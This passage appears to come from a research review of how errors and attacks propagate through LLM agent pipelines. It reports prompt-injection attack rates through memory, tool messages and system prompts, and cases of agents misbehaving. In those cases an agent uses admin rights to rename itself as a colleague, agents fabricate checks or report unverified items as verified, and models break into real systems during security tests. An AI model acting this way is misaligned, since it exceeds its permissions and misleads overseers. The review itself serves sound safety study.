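and about 11% of errors would slip past all three. In fact 23.1% did. The first check caught 75.4%, and the other two together added only 1.5 points, because the errors they caught were mostly ones that the first had caught already. Anyone who wants to predict a whole system's behavior from local measurements, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes, has to deal with this overlap.

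### Lost, late and incomplete messages

A message can also go wrong between two agents that both work correctly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made messages disappear, arrive late, or arrive with old, altered or missing content. They tested three models and three workflows on 100 tasks, including running an online shop, answering questions about a web forum and fixing software.

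In the sequential workflow, a Planner sends a request to a Worker, which uses tools and sends its evidence to a Verifier, which reports to a final decision agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a Supervisor delegates to the Worker and judges the Worker's evidence itself. The "flat" workflow is the sequential one with an extra channel that sends the Worker's evidence directly to the final agent.

Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. A different mix of workflows and faults would give a very different rate, so this one reflects the experiment's design more than agents in general. Under faults, the sequential and hierarchical workflows succeeded in just over 3% of runs, and the flat one in 53.0%. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment targeted the same message, the evidence the Worker sends for verification.

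Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total, and 20.7% of those were silent. The rate depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence partly delivered | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

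A program can detect a missing message, for instance with a timeout, but an incomplete message may look normal. If "printer, 2,480 euros, ask the owner first" arrives as "printer, 2,480 euros", nothing in the message shows the payment agent that the instruction to ask the owner is missing.

The 76.2% should be read with care because the scoring may require proper evidence as well as a correct answer. In the example that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail, the Verifier accepted a message despite three missing evidence fields, but the final answer was right. An auditor might call that a failure even if a user who only wanted the answer might not.

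### What the agents can still find out

The position of a lost message mattered too, though not in a fixed order. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of message: requests to the Worker, observations that its tools return, and the evidence it hands over at the end. These are the success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash on administrative tasks for an online shop, counting only tasks that it solved when undisturbed:

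| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

A lost observation often did no lasting harm because the Worker was still using its tools and could look again. Of 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 later received another table of data from the shop, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no further table failed. The Worker had finished using its tools by the time it handed over its evidence, and only the flat workflow still had a copy of that evidence.

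On the forum, software and office tasks, by contrast, losing a request or an observation always made the task fail, and the run logs contain no later attempt to fetch the information. A ranking of messages by importance would therefore differ from task to task. *SSCBench* (2026) raises a related problem for testing. A score based on outcomes treats two runs with the same fault and the same outcome as equal, even if only one of them gave the agent information that contradicted the error.

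Changing the workflow recovered far more failed runs than changing the model. On 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another of the three models recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) similarly concludes that increasing scale does not improve tolerance of faults in tool results.

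The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is somewhat lopsided, however. They corrupted only the main route, so the extra channel still carried an intact copy of the evidence. No model can report the contents of a table it never received. When the fault occurred before the two routes split, the flat workflow's advantage was under one percentage point.

Workflows with the same name can also differ in how well they withstand errors. In their 2024 study of faulty agents, Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical systems were the most robust, with an average performance loss of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for flat systems and 23.7% for linear ones. But in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the hierarchical workflow did no better than the sequential one. The top agent in the 2024 study compared several answers to the same question, while the Supervisor in *When Messages Go Wrong* had only one Worker's evidence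 and nothing to compare it with.

Resending a message protects against loss, but it doesn't help if the message is wrong. In that case, an agent has to notice the problem and get the information again from the source. Zhou and colleagues tested a safeguard that checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent and rereads the source if it isn't. In a small test of corrupted evidence, with 18 runs per condition, all the sequential runs failed without protection. With a combined safeguard, they all succeeded when the fault affected only the first delivery, but all failed when it also corrupted the recovery messages. The flat workflow succeeded in that last condition, but it failed every time when the fault reached both of its channels.

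Rereading only after a failed check triggered no extra reading in undisturbed runs, and it saved two web requests per run compared with always reading twice. For the invoice agents, the equivalent would be to reopen the file when the total doesn't match the items, rather than ask the first agent to repeat its message.

An extra channel mainly removes failures that an owner would have noticed anyway. In the matched runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from about 95% to 32%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6% and made up about half of the failures that remained.

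### Feedback loops and obedient models

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 15 types of fault in three existing multi-agent systems. In MetaGPT, agents write code in a fixed sequence of roles but share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a Judge that can send a faulty answer back for revision. In Camel, two agents shop online by talking to each other. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The score was the share of normally solved tasks that the system still solved with the fault.

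When Jia and colleagues made a plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT kept only 43.8% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic kept over 89% with either model. They credit Table-Critic's feedback loop, which gives the system a chance to find and revise a bad plan. That is plausible, but MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect.

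The shared pool seems to have helped MetaGPT in other cases. When important information disappeared from an agent's memory, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its tasks because agents could find the missing details in the pool. Camel, which has no pool, kept about 67%.

Duplicated, circular and misdirected messages did little harm in MetaGPT, which still completed over 93% of its tasks. A duplicate leaves the original message in place, and MetaGPT's ordinary program code filters out such extras before any model reads them. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports a failure rate of 80.2%, but most of the faults that Zhou and colleagues injected removed or altered something the next agent needed.

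Stronger models were not always more robust. When Jia and colleagues inserted invented facts into MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 kept 45.3% of its tasks and DeepSeek-V3 only 23.3%. GPT-5 was better at comparing a message with the original specification. The order reversed in the "Blind Trust" test, where the researchers put errors into the reasoning that Table-Critic's Judge had to assess and told the Judge to trust that reasoning unconditionally. GPT-5 kept 6.3% of its tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the reasoning anyway and kept 70.6%.

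This fault is partly an instruction not to look for faults, so a model that obeys it counts as failing. A model that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones, so the result doesn't show that weaker models make safer checkers. It does suggest that developers should protect a checker's instructions at least as carefully as the messages it checks.

### How much re-derivability explains

The strict definition, in terms of the original task, fits the arithmetic pipeline because a word problem contains everything needed to solve it. It fits the message faults less well, because a request to find two book titles in a shop's records doesn't contain the titles, and showing the final agent the request again would not replace a lost table. To cover those cases, the definition must include any source that the fault has not reached, such as a second copy of the evidence or a website the agent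 can reread.

With that change, the idea explains much of what Zhou and colleagues found, including why the flat workflow succeeded after the two routes split but had no advantage before. It also fits several results in *MAS-FIRE*, such as the finding that faults in the user's instructions were among the most damaging. MetaGPT still succeeded on at most 13.7% of its tasks when the instructions were contradictory or vague, because the shared pool held nothing more reliable than the instructions themselves.

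But the broader definition is less informative, because it nearly reduces to the claim that agents can recover information if they can still get it. It is mainly useful for identifying cases where recovery is impossible, and much less useful for predicting whether an agent will recover information when it could.

Bu and colleagues repeated their experiment on six other kinds of task, including grid navigation. Phi-4 solved every grid problem in the undisturbed pipeline. With the fault it solved 3.3%, and letting all the later stages see the problem raised that only to 5.8%. The same change raised Qwen3-14B's score from 2.5% to 22.5%. Llama, by far the worst of the four models at arithmetic, recovered best, from 24.2% to 53.3%, so a lack of ability is not an obvious explanation for poor recovery.

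Even in the arithmetic experiment, the faulty Qwen3-14B pipeline failed on 45 of the 120 problems no matter how many stages saw the question. One direct call, without the fault, solved 29 of those 45. When Bu and colleagues replaced the false message with a short, meaningless line, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.2%, although every later stage could see the problem in both cases. The false message therefore made Phi-4 fail on problems it could otherwise solve. The same replacement made no detectable difference on the two Qwen models.

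*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a first agent's answer leads a second agent into error. The second agent received all the evidence for each question, with or without the first agent's answer. The tasks included database queries and questions about documents. The second agent could solve 2,667 of the items from the evidence alone. When it also saw the first agent's answer, it got 297 of them wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the second agent had adopted the first agent's specific wrong answer.

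Simple remedies did not help much. On the document questions, the second agent made such mistakes about as often when the researchers labelled the message as unverified tool output, and explicitly telling it to prioritize the evidence did not reduce them. Letting the agent answer before it saw the message did not restore its use of the evidence either. In many of the written explanations, the agent cited the correct evidence and then gave the wrong answer.

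Kwon's product leaves this possibility out, because in those experiments someone always told the model that it had made a mistake. In an ordinary pipeline nobody tells the agent, so it has to decide for itself to go back to the source and then trust the source over the message. Re-derivability measures whether a correction is possible, but whether the agent takes these two steps depends on the model and its instructions.

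Withholding all messages between agents also removes the correct ones, which are useful. Gong and colleagues found that withholding messages lowered scores by 21 to 25 points on the items where the first agent had been right. Over all items, the help from correct messages and the harm from wrong ones almost cancelled out. A filter that removes suspicious messages helps only if it is accurate enough, as with the monitor's alarms for written reasoning. On database queries, where the first agent was wrong 61% of the time, at least 66% of the removed messages would have to be wrong for the filter to help. On a set of document questions, where the first agent was wrong only 13% of the time, the threshold was 94%.

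## Where a corruption enters and whether the result is unsafe

Most of the experiments so far scored results as right or wrong, which doesn't show whether an action was safe. An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for example by paying the printer correctly but also sending the firm's bank details to a stranger.

The risk also depends on whether a corruption is accidental or deliberate. The average effect of many errors is informative when the errors are accidental, as when a scanner misreads digits, but a low average doesn't show that an agent is safe from an attacker who looks for the most damaging text to plant in an invoice. In the bit-flip experiments on agents, for example, one selected fault greatly increased the success rate of attacks, while random faults barely increased it.

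### One hazard at six stages

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark that introduces the same hazard at different stages of one agent's work. The agent runs on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and uses 15 tools, such as "put", "pour" and "turn on", to control a simulated household. Each test combines a harmless task, such as moving a book to a table, with a dangerous one, such as pouring water onto a television.

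Keeping the hazard, the tools and the model fixed isolates the effect of the stage where the corruption enters. An agent might be more willing to leave scissors on the floor than to pour water onto a television. If a benchmark tested the scissors by corrupting memory and the water by corrupting tool results, that difference between hazards would look like a difference between stages.

These are the results without any protection:

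| Stage | Origin of the fault | Hazard occurred | Harmless task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Attack | 100% | 74.1% |
| Memory | Attack | 100% | 73.3% |
| Planning | Attack | 100% | 100% |
| Tool selection | Accident | 57.8% | 97.8% |
| Tool execution | Accident | 95.6% | 0% |
| Tool result | Attack | 54.8% | 67.4% |

The attacks on input, memory and planning always succeeded, so the benchmark can't rank those three stages. The planning attack also enters through the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. It therefore tests whether the agent follows those instructions when it plans, not what happens when a finished plan is corrupted.

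In the accidental fault at tool execution, the experimenters change the household itself, so the danger exists before the agent can respond. The 95.6% figure is therefore little evidence of how errors spread. In the one at tool selection, they replace the agent's chosen call with a dangerous one. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why this succeeded only 57.8% of the time, when one might expect it to succeed nearly always. Perhaps a single call often can't complete a hazard that takes several steps.

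The small difference between tool selection and tool results is probably due to chance. Xiao and colleagues also ran the agent with guards, some of which never raised an alarm and so left it effectively unprotected. In those runs, the rate varied from 46.7% to 64.4% for tool selection and from 51.1% to 56.3% for tool results. The gap between tool results and the three earlier attacks is much too large to be due to chance. But the form of the attack changes along with the stage, so the stage may not account for the whole gap.

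A guard that checked each tool call before it ran cut the hazard rate to 2.2% or less at five of the six stages, because hazards entering at those stages had to pass through a tool call to do harm. The guard failed at tool execution, where the danger arises after the check. Its rules closely matched the hazards in the benchmark, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. It also couldn't always get the agent back to its original, harmless task. After attacks through tool results, the agent finished that task safely in 79.3% of runs.

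The planning attack would be the hardest for an owner to notice, because the agent both completed the harmless task and caused the hazard every time.

### Which sources an agent trusts

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on seven agents that order food, arrange services in shops and book travel. The 750 tasks cover five entry points: the user's instructions, outside content such as product descriptions, the agent's memory, messages from its own tools, and its system prompt. An attack counted as successful if the agent broke a safety rule for that setting, for example by paying from an account that didn't belong to the user. In one case, an agent recognised the user's allergy but ordered a product containing the allergen after reading false product data. A language model judged the runs. Two people checked each verdict and corrected fewer than 5%.

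In food delivery, attacks succeeded on average 20.3% of the time when they came through user instructions and 11.1% when they came through outside content. Attacks through memory succeeded more than half the time against every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks through tool messages succeeded more than 80% of the time against Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all three settings.

Product descriptions and tool messages would both count as tool results in the *S³* benchmark, yet attacks through them succeed at very different rates. Zheng and colleagues think this is because agents treat messages from their own tools as authoritative. If so, "tool result" is too broad a stage for a safety test. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the attacks also differed between the two sources.

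Adding the safety rules to the agents' instructions helped much more against attacks from some sources than from others. In food delivery, it lowered the average attack success rate to 4.6% for user instructions and 4.4% for outside content, but attacks still succeeded 45.3% of the time through tool messages and 43.4% through the system prompt.

Zheng and colleagues could switch explicit reasoning on and off in four of the agents. Reasoning made all four more vulnerable to attacks through the system prompt in every setting, by up to 42 percentage points, and usually more vulnerable to attacks through tool messages. For other sources, the effect depended on the model:

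- With reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 8 points less vulnerable to attacks through memory in all three settings.
- Kimi K2 was 2 to 16 points less vulnerable to attacks through user instructions.
- Qwen-Plus was 14 to 30 points more vulnerable to attacks through user instructions, and 6 to 26 points more vulnerable to attacks through memory.
- For outside content, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by 6 points in travel booking, while Qwen-Plus got worse by 18 points in food delivery.

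Each combination of setting and entry point had 50 tasks, so a change of 2 points is a single task, and chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Chance is much less likely to explain the system-prompt result, which went the same way for every model in every setting.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models use reasoning to justify instructions from sources they already treat as reliable. This would also explain why reasoning models recover so well from wrong steps in school maths, because the wrong step contradicts the question, which the model treats as more reliable than its own working. A hostile system prompt may not contradict anything the model treats as more reliable.

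*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) found an even larger difference between entry points. Without enforced safety checks, attacks on the agent's plan succeeded 48.3% of the time, while attacks through tool output succeeded in 2 of 110 runs (1.8%). However, the planning attacks put a harmful step directly into the plan and restored it whenever the agent revised the plan, whereas the tool-output attacks had to get the model to add the step itself. The 48.3% therefore measures how often a harmful step survived, and the 1.8% measures how often the agent adopted one.

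The success rate of the planning attacks also ranged from 4.2% to 72.4%, so the weakest did little better than the attacks through tool output. Wang gives the number of runs behind the 48.3% figure as 203 in one place and 723 in another, so its precision is hard to judge.

Attacks through tool results succeeded 54.8% of the time in the *S³* benchmark and 1.8% of the time in Wang's. The studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so their absolute rates don't transfer from one agent to another. The ranking of attacks was more consistent across studies, with attacks on memory, plans or the system prompt mostly succeeding more often than attacks through outside content.

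That order still doesn't rank the stages by risk, because attackers can reach some more easily than others. Any seller can write a product description, but few people can change an agent's system prompt. As with bit flips in a processor, the risk also depends on how often attackers target a stage.

### Accidents and attacks in tool results

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested both accidents and attacks at a single stage, the tool response. Their program records a normal run, then replays it with the stored tool responses, corrupting one of them. Once the agent departs from the original run, new tool calls go to the real tools. They tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types.

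Eight of the twelve fault types imitate accidents. Four of these are execution faults, such as a timeout or a denied permission, and four are data-quality faults, such as an outdated figure or an empty result with no error message. The remaining four types are security faults, in which the tool supplies hostile content.

Fixed rules scored each run on what the agent did, for instance whether it sent data to a forbidden address. Separately, a language model read each run and chose one of four labels: recovered, stopped safely, propagated or crashed. It was supposed to choose "propagated" if the agent had treated faulty or malicious data as correct.

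| Faults | Failed the fixed checks | Judged as propagated |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 8.0% | – |
| Data quality | 52.5% | – |
| Security | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| All | 22.8% | 52% |

In the fixed checks, the agents seemed to handle obvious faults well and plausible ones badly, much as missing messages between agents were easier to detect than incomplete ones. For example, when the task was to find India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, three of the five configurations reported it as current.

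The judge's overall propagation rate is hard to reconcile with those checks. If the judge scored every run, its rates of 52% overall and 4% for security faults imply a rate of about 76% for the other two groups combined. Even if it labelled every data-quality run as propagated, it must also have labelled at least half of the execution runs that way. Yet the agents passed 92% of the fixed checks in the execution runs.

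Mazumder and Lia treat the judge's rate as an upper bound because the judge may apply the label too often. That is plausible for the overall rate but doubtful for the security faults, where the fixed checks found twice as many failures as the judge did.

The judge seems to label the runs much as people do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, its choices among the four labels matched those of two human annotators at 0.87 and 0.75, and the annotators matched each other at 0.85. But a label can't show that the fault caused the behaviour, which requires a comparison with the undisturbed run. It also can't show harm, since "propagated" covers both quoting an old census and sending private data to a stranger, so the 52% is not a rate of unsafe actions.

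The 4% is closer to one, but it averages quite different attacks. By the fixed checks, the agents never obeyed an instruction planted in the tool's response, but they failed 22% of the scenarios that tried to extract data. The scenarios were also fixed, and some came from published benchmarks, whereas a determined attacker would try other approaches after a failure.

Repeating the call was the most effective remedy for timeouts. With automatic retries, the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three. Retries are safe for a tool that only looks something up, but they can be dangerous for one that changes something.

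### Repeating an action that already happened

Suppose the payment service pays the printer, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, it will be wrong whenever the connection failed before the payment was made.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what happens after accidental interruptions like this. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Developers often achieve this by giving each request a fixed identifier, which the receiving system stores to ignore duplicates. Xu first collected tool calls from two language models, then ran them through a test program that crashed, lost replies or delivered requests twice. The calls added alerts, updated support tickets or moved cases to a new status.

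Three simpler versions of the program lacked protection against duplicates. In each, crashes and double deliveries led to a repeated effect in 117 of 200 runs, and lost or delayed replies did so in 66 of 100. The version with full safeguards had no repeats in either test.

The 66% depends entirely on the mix of actions, and an agent that used only one type of action would have scored either 0% or 100%. All 66 runs that added an alert or updated a ticket repeated the effect, and none of the 34 runs that changed a case's status did. The receiving system rejects a status change if the case is no longer in the required status, so its rules determined whether a retry did damage.

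An agent can avoid repeating an action without knowing whether the action took place. Xu tested a version that kept the identifiers but didn't check the receiving system's records after a fault. It never repeated an action, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. The full version checked the records and resolved all of these cases.

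With this protection, the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when the experimenter disrupted the saving of that evidence.

Xu counts repeated records, which are not always harmful. Writing the same update to a ticket a second time may change nothing, while paying an invoice twice costs money. The runs reuse tool calls from only 24 constructed cases, so the counts come from few distinct situations. No model took part once the faults began, so the study tests the program around the model. A model that checked the bank balance before retrying might avoid some duplicates.

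Even so, errors at the action stage are harder to correct than earlier ones. An agent can bypass or repair a wrong figure in its reasoning before it pays, but after paying twice it can only try to get the money back.

### Robots that finish the task unsafely

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot arms. They tested two control models that turn camera images, and in one case also a written instruction, into movements. The models don't call tools or write out their reasoning, so they are not language-model agents. The faults imitate accidents, such as a hidden object in the camera image, a garbled instruction, a slippery surface or a delayed command.

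Eight fault types each appeared in 200 runs. Seven led to a safety violation in 33.5% to 42.5% of runs, whether they affected the image, the instruction, the objects or the movement. The eighth changed when one arm released a block to the other, and it caused a violation in all 200 runs. It applies to only one of the six tasks, so this result doesn't show that timing faults are the most dangerous in general.

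Five of those seven rates lie between 33.5% and 34.0%, which is surprising for such different faults. The tasks or the control models may have produced violations in about a third of runs regardless of the fault. Tian and colleagues report no violations in runs without faults, but this may follow from how they scored the runs. In the runs with faults, every violation they counted occurred after the robot encountered the specific danger the fault was meant to create. Runs without faults contain no such danger, so their rate of zero may not be a valid baseline.

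Tian and colleagues provide more useful evidence on runs that succeed despite being unsafe. In a separate comparison, 182 of 515 valid runs violated a safety rule, and the robot still completed the task in 82 of them. In one example, the original task was to put the container on the plate, but the instruction was to put the plate on the container. The robot released the container in the wrong position and later completed the original task. Some of these violations may be minor, because Tian and colleagues count any release more than 5 centimetres off centre as a violation.

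### Counting attacks by stage

Another way to look for the weakest stage is to count published attacks. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and divided an agent's work into eight stages. They found that most attacks target reasoning and action selection, and the fewest target reflection, in which an agent reviews its own work before it finishes. Benchmarks include many tests of user requests and tool responses but few of reflection or of messages between agents.

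These counts mainly measure where researchers have looked. A stage may have few published attacks because it resists them or because few researchers have tried. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation for reflection, because the survey describes an attack that changed how thoroughly an agent checked its own work. In some cases the agent kept checking and used up to 194% more tokens, and in others it stopped too early and its accuracy fell by about 22%.

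Such counts also depend on the definition of success. Shahriar and colleagues describe WASP, a web-agent benchmark in which simple attacks diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's whole goal in at most 17%. A list of successful attacks could include WASP based on either figure.

To estimate how vulnerable a stage is, researchers need the number of comparable attempts as well as the number of successes. The *S³* benchmark provides both for six stages, but it doesn't test reasoning or reflection separately, and it never tests an accident and an attack at the same stage. *AgentCheck* tests both accidents and attacks on tool results, and its agents failed more often after accidents that corrupted the data than after attacks. The available harm rates for memory and planning come only from attacks, so none of these studies measured how often a language-model agent does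 harm after an accidental error in its memory, such as an outdated note that the owner's payment limit is 3,000 euros.

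## What records of failed runs show

Researchers chose most of the errors described so far. Records of ordinary failed runs contain errors that arose on their own, so they can show which kinds of errors agents make and where those errors begin. But someone has to work out afterwards which step went wrong first.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, through the company chat where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague in a message addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

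An owner would have noticed the missing server, but probably not the renamed account. Two tool results contained evidence of the mix-up, but the agent reacted to neither. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the old name, because the name was stored in the chat system, not in the agent's memory.

### The origins of 95 failures

The same study traced the origins of 95 other failures. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which two multi-agent systems failed to answer research questions. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, reading each record in full and completing a form with 38 fields. It looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, then recorded where agents reused the wrong information, whether anything contradicted it, whether anyone flagged a problem, and where the failure became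 visible.

In the Who&When runs, the failure originated a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. Two thirds of these runs came from a system with a median run length of nine steps, so an "early" error is often in the second message.

In 40 of the 95 runs, the failure began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In 25, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it never performed. In another 10, an agent misread or dropped an observation. In 10 more, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question and could not reconstruct it.

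In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had this evidence in its prompt and did nothing about it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of them, an agent that was supposed to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

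An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the wrong information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the agent to loop. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

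Some of these results follow partly from how the researchers defined an origin. If a response had completely removed an error, that error would not have reached the failure and could not have counted as its origin. The finding that no response removed the wrong information is therefore almost true by definition. Choosing the earliest qualifying error also favours early origins. Human annotators had already labelled a decisive mistake in each Who&When run, and Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the mistake that the humans labelled and a different error caused the failure, so masking occurs even in runs that fail.

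Researchers can't tell from failed runs alone how often agents ignore evidence of an error. Suppose agents encounter such evidence in 1,000 runs. They use it and succeed in 900, and ignore it and fail in the other 100. A collection of failures would contain only those 100 runs, and agents would have ignored the evidence in all of them. The 88% figure is therefore compatible with agents usually noticing their mistakes. To find the real rate, researchers would also have to annotate successful runs in the same way.

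Claude's annotations also need checking, because no human annotated a sample with the same form and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. One finding came from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one of the two systems, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The blocked request came from the coordinator, but in 21 of the 25 runs Who&When's human annotators blamed a different agent, which may well have made mistakes but did not write the answer that was marked wrong.

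The kind of record also affects which faults appear common. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classified 385 faults from the bug reports and code fixes of 40 agent software projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software the project relied on (21.9%). Developers file bug reports about problems they can fix in code, so the reports are less likely to include a model's poor decisions.

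### Repairs that pass their tests

A collection of known failures also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. To find those, researchers have to look for damage in runs that seem to have succeeded.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' repairs of security weaknesses in Python code. The researchers first kept only repairs that were valid Python and passed the available functional checks. An automatic analyser then searched the code for known dangerous patterns, and a scoring rule estimated how easily an attacker could exploit it. A person reviewed every repair that either method flagged.

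In one task, a program built a system command from text a user typed, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless text.

*Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same team, used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By coincidence, it also ended with 95 cases.

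| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | 7 | 6 |
| Models | 1 (GPT-4o-mini) | 6 |
| Valid runs | 1,030 | 3,684 |
| Repairs flagged for review | 252 | 331 |
| Confirmed silent failures | 170 (16.5%) | 95 (2.6%) |

Better models may explain much of the drop, but the frameworks also changed, and the first study chose some of its tasks to find more examples of particular failures. Both rates are minimums, because nobody reviewed repairs that neither method had flagged. The second study's 95 cases come from only 19 tasks, one of which supplied 16 cases.

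### Where the silent failures began

In the first study, Bai and colleagues attributed each failure to the first agent whose output showed the problem. Multi-agent systems produced 115 of the 170 failures, and 87 of those began in a plan or design, before any agent had written the code. For example, one program let users request files by name. The planning agent divided the repair into reading the file and formatting the response, but omitted any restriction on which files a user could request. The next agent implemented the plan as written. A reviewer then checked that the features were complete and approved the code.

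Reviewers rarely flagged the problem in these cases. But the 170 cases exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and the system fixed, so they don't show how often reviewers miss weaknesses.

The second study used a stricter procedure to locate the origin. A language model read each record one turn at a time, without seeing later turns, and scored how well the agent's written reasoning dealt with security. It had to support every score above zero with an exact quotation. A separate program compared successive versions of the file to find when the weak code appeared. Under a fixed rule, the origin was the earliest turn at which the agent settled on an inadequate defence or passed over the security requirement. If there was no such turn, the origin was the change that introduced the weak code.

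In 73 of the 95 cases, the agent received a file that already contained the weakness and failed to remove it. The agent introduced the weakness in 19 cases, and in the remaining 3 the weakness had no identifiable location in the code. By the rule, 51 failures began with a neglected requirement, 37 with an inadequate defence and only 5 with the code change. In one case, the planning agent chose an encryption method that leaves patterns in the data visible, two turns before another agent wrote the code.

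In 14 of the 19 cases where an agent introduced the weakness, the origin came before the code. The other five records had only one message, so there was no earlier turn to choose. The rule favours early origins because it searches for the earliest candidate and cannot place the origin after the code change. When a second model repeated the scoring, the type of origin matched in 92% of the cases that both models could place, but the turn matched in only 78%. No human labelled the origins, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Bai and colleagues also point out that an early origin doesn't prove that a correction at that turn would have prevented the failure.

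### Do silent failures always build up gradually?

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, claims that "No silent failure is instant." In this account, which appeared in June, every such failure is a sum of small deviations:

observable error = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Each δ is too small to trigger an alarm, and the failure becomes noticeable only after enough of them accumulate. Liu, who works for a technology company, proposes safeguards against this build-up.

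The security repairs show that the claim does not hold in every case. In 22 of the 95 cases in the second study, the agent delivered the repair in a single message, so there was no series of turns over which errors could accumulate. Liu's theory measures growth over rounds of interaction, so it does not cover small slips that might add up within one message. In the 73 cases of inherited weaknesses, the whole weakness was present before the agent did anything. The faulty messages between agents are also evidence against the claim, since a single incomplete message was often enough to cause a silent failure.

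In the 95 failed question-answering runs, agents reused the wrong information in a median of five recorded steps between its origin and the visible failure, which can make the claim seem plausible. But repeating an error doesn't add a new one, and the original error may have been large from the start. A made-up fact typically reached the final answer within five steps, while a misread observation took 8.5. Some runs fit Liu's description better. The annotation recorded gradual drift in 36 runs, and in 34 a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

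Liu's own experiments are also mixed. In one series, data consistency fell from 87.4% after two handoffs to 23.5% after ten, which is good evidence that losses can accumulate in a long chain. In another, several workers wrote to the same data without any protection, so a single collision was enough to corrupt it. Two workers corrupted the data in 71.9% of trials and ten workers in 98.46%.

The theory's formula has a further problem. Liu defines disorder, S, as a weighted average of three error rates, so it can never exceed 1, but also says that it grows exponentially:

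S(t) = S₀ × e^(0.0046t)

where t counts rounds of interaction. With a starting value of 0.2, this formula reaches 1 after about 350 rounds and then gives impossible values. At most, it could describe an early stage of the decline.

### A false premise carried into real systems

None of the 95 question-answering failures damaged anything outside its test environment, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to obtain a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

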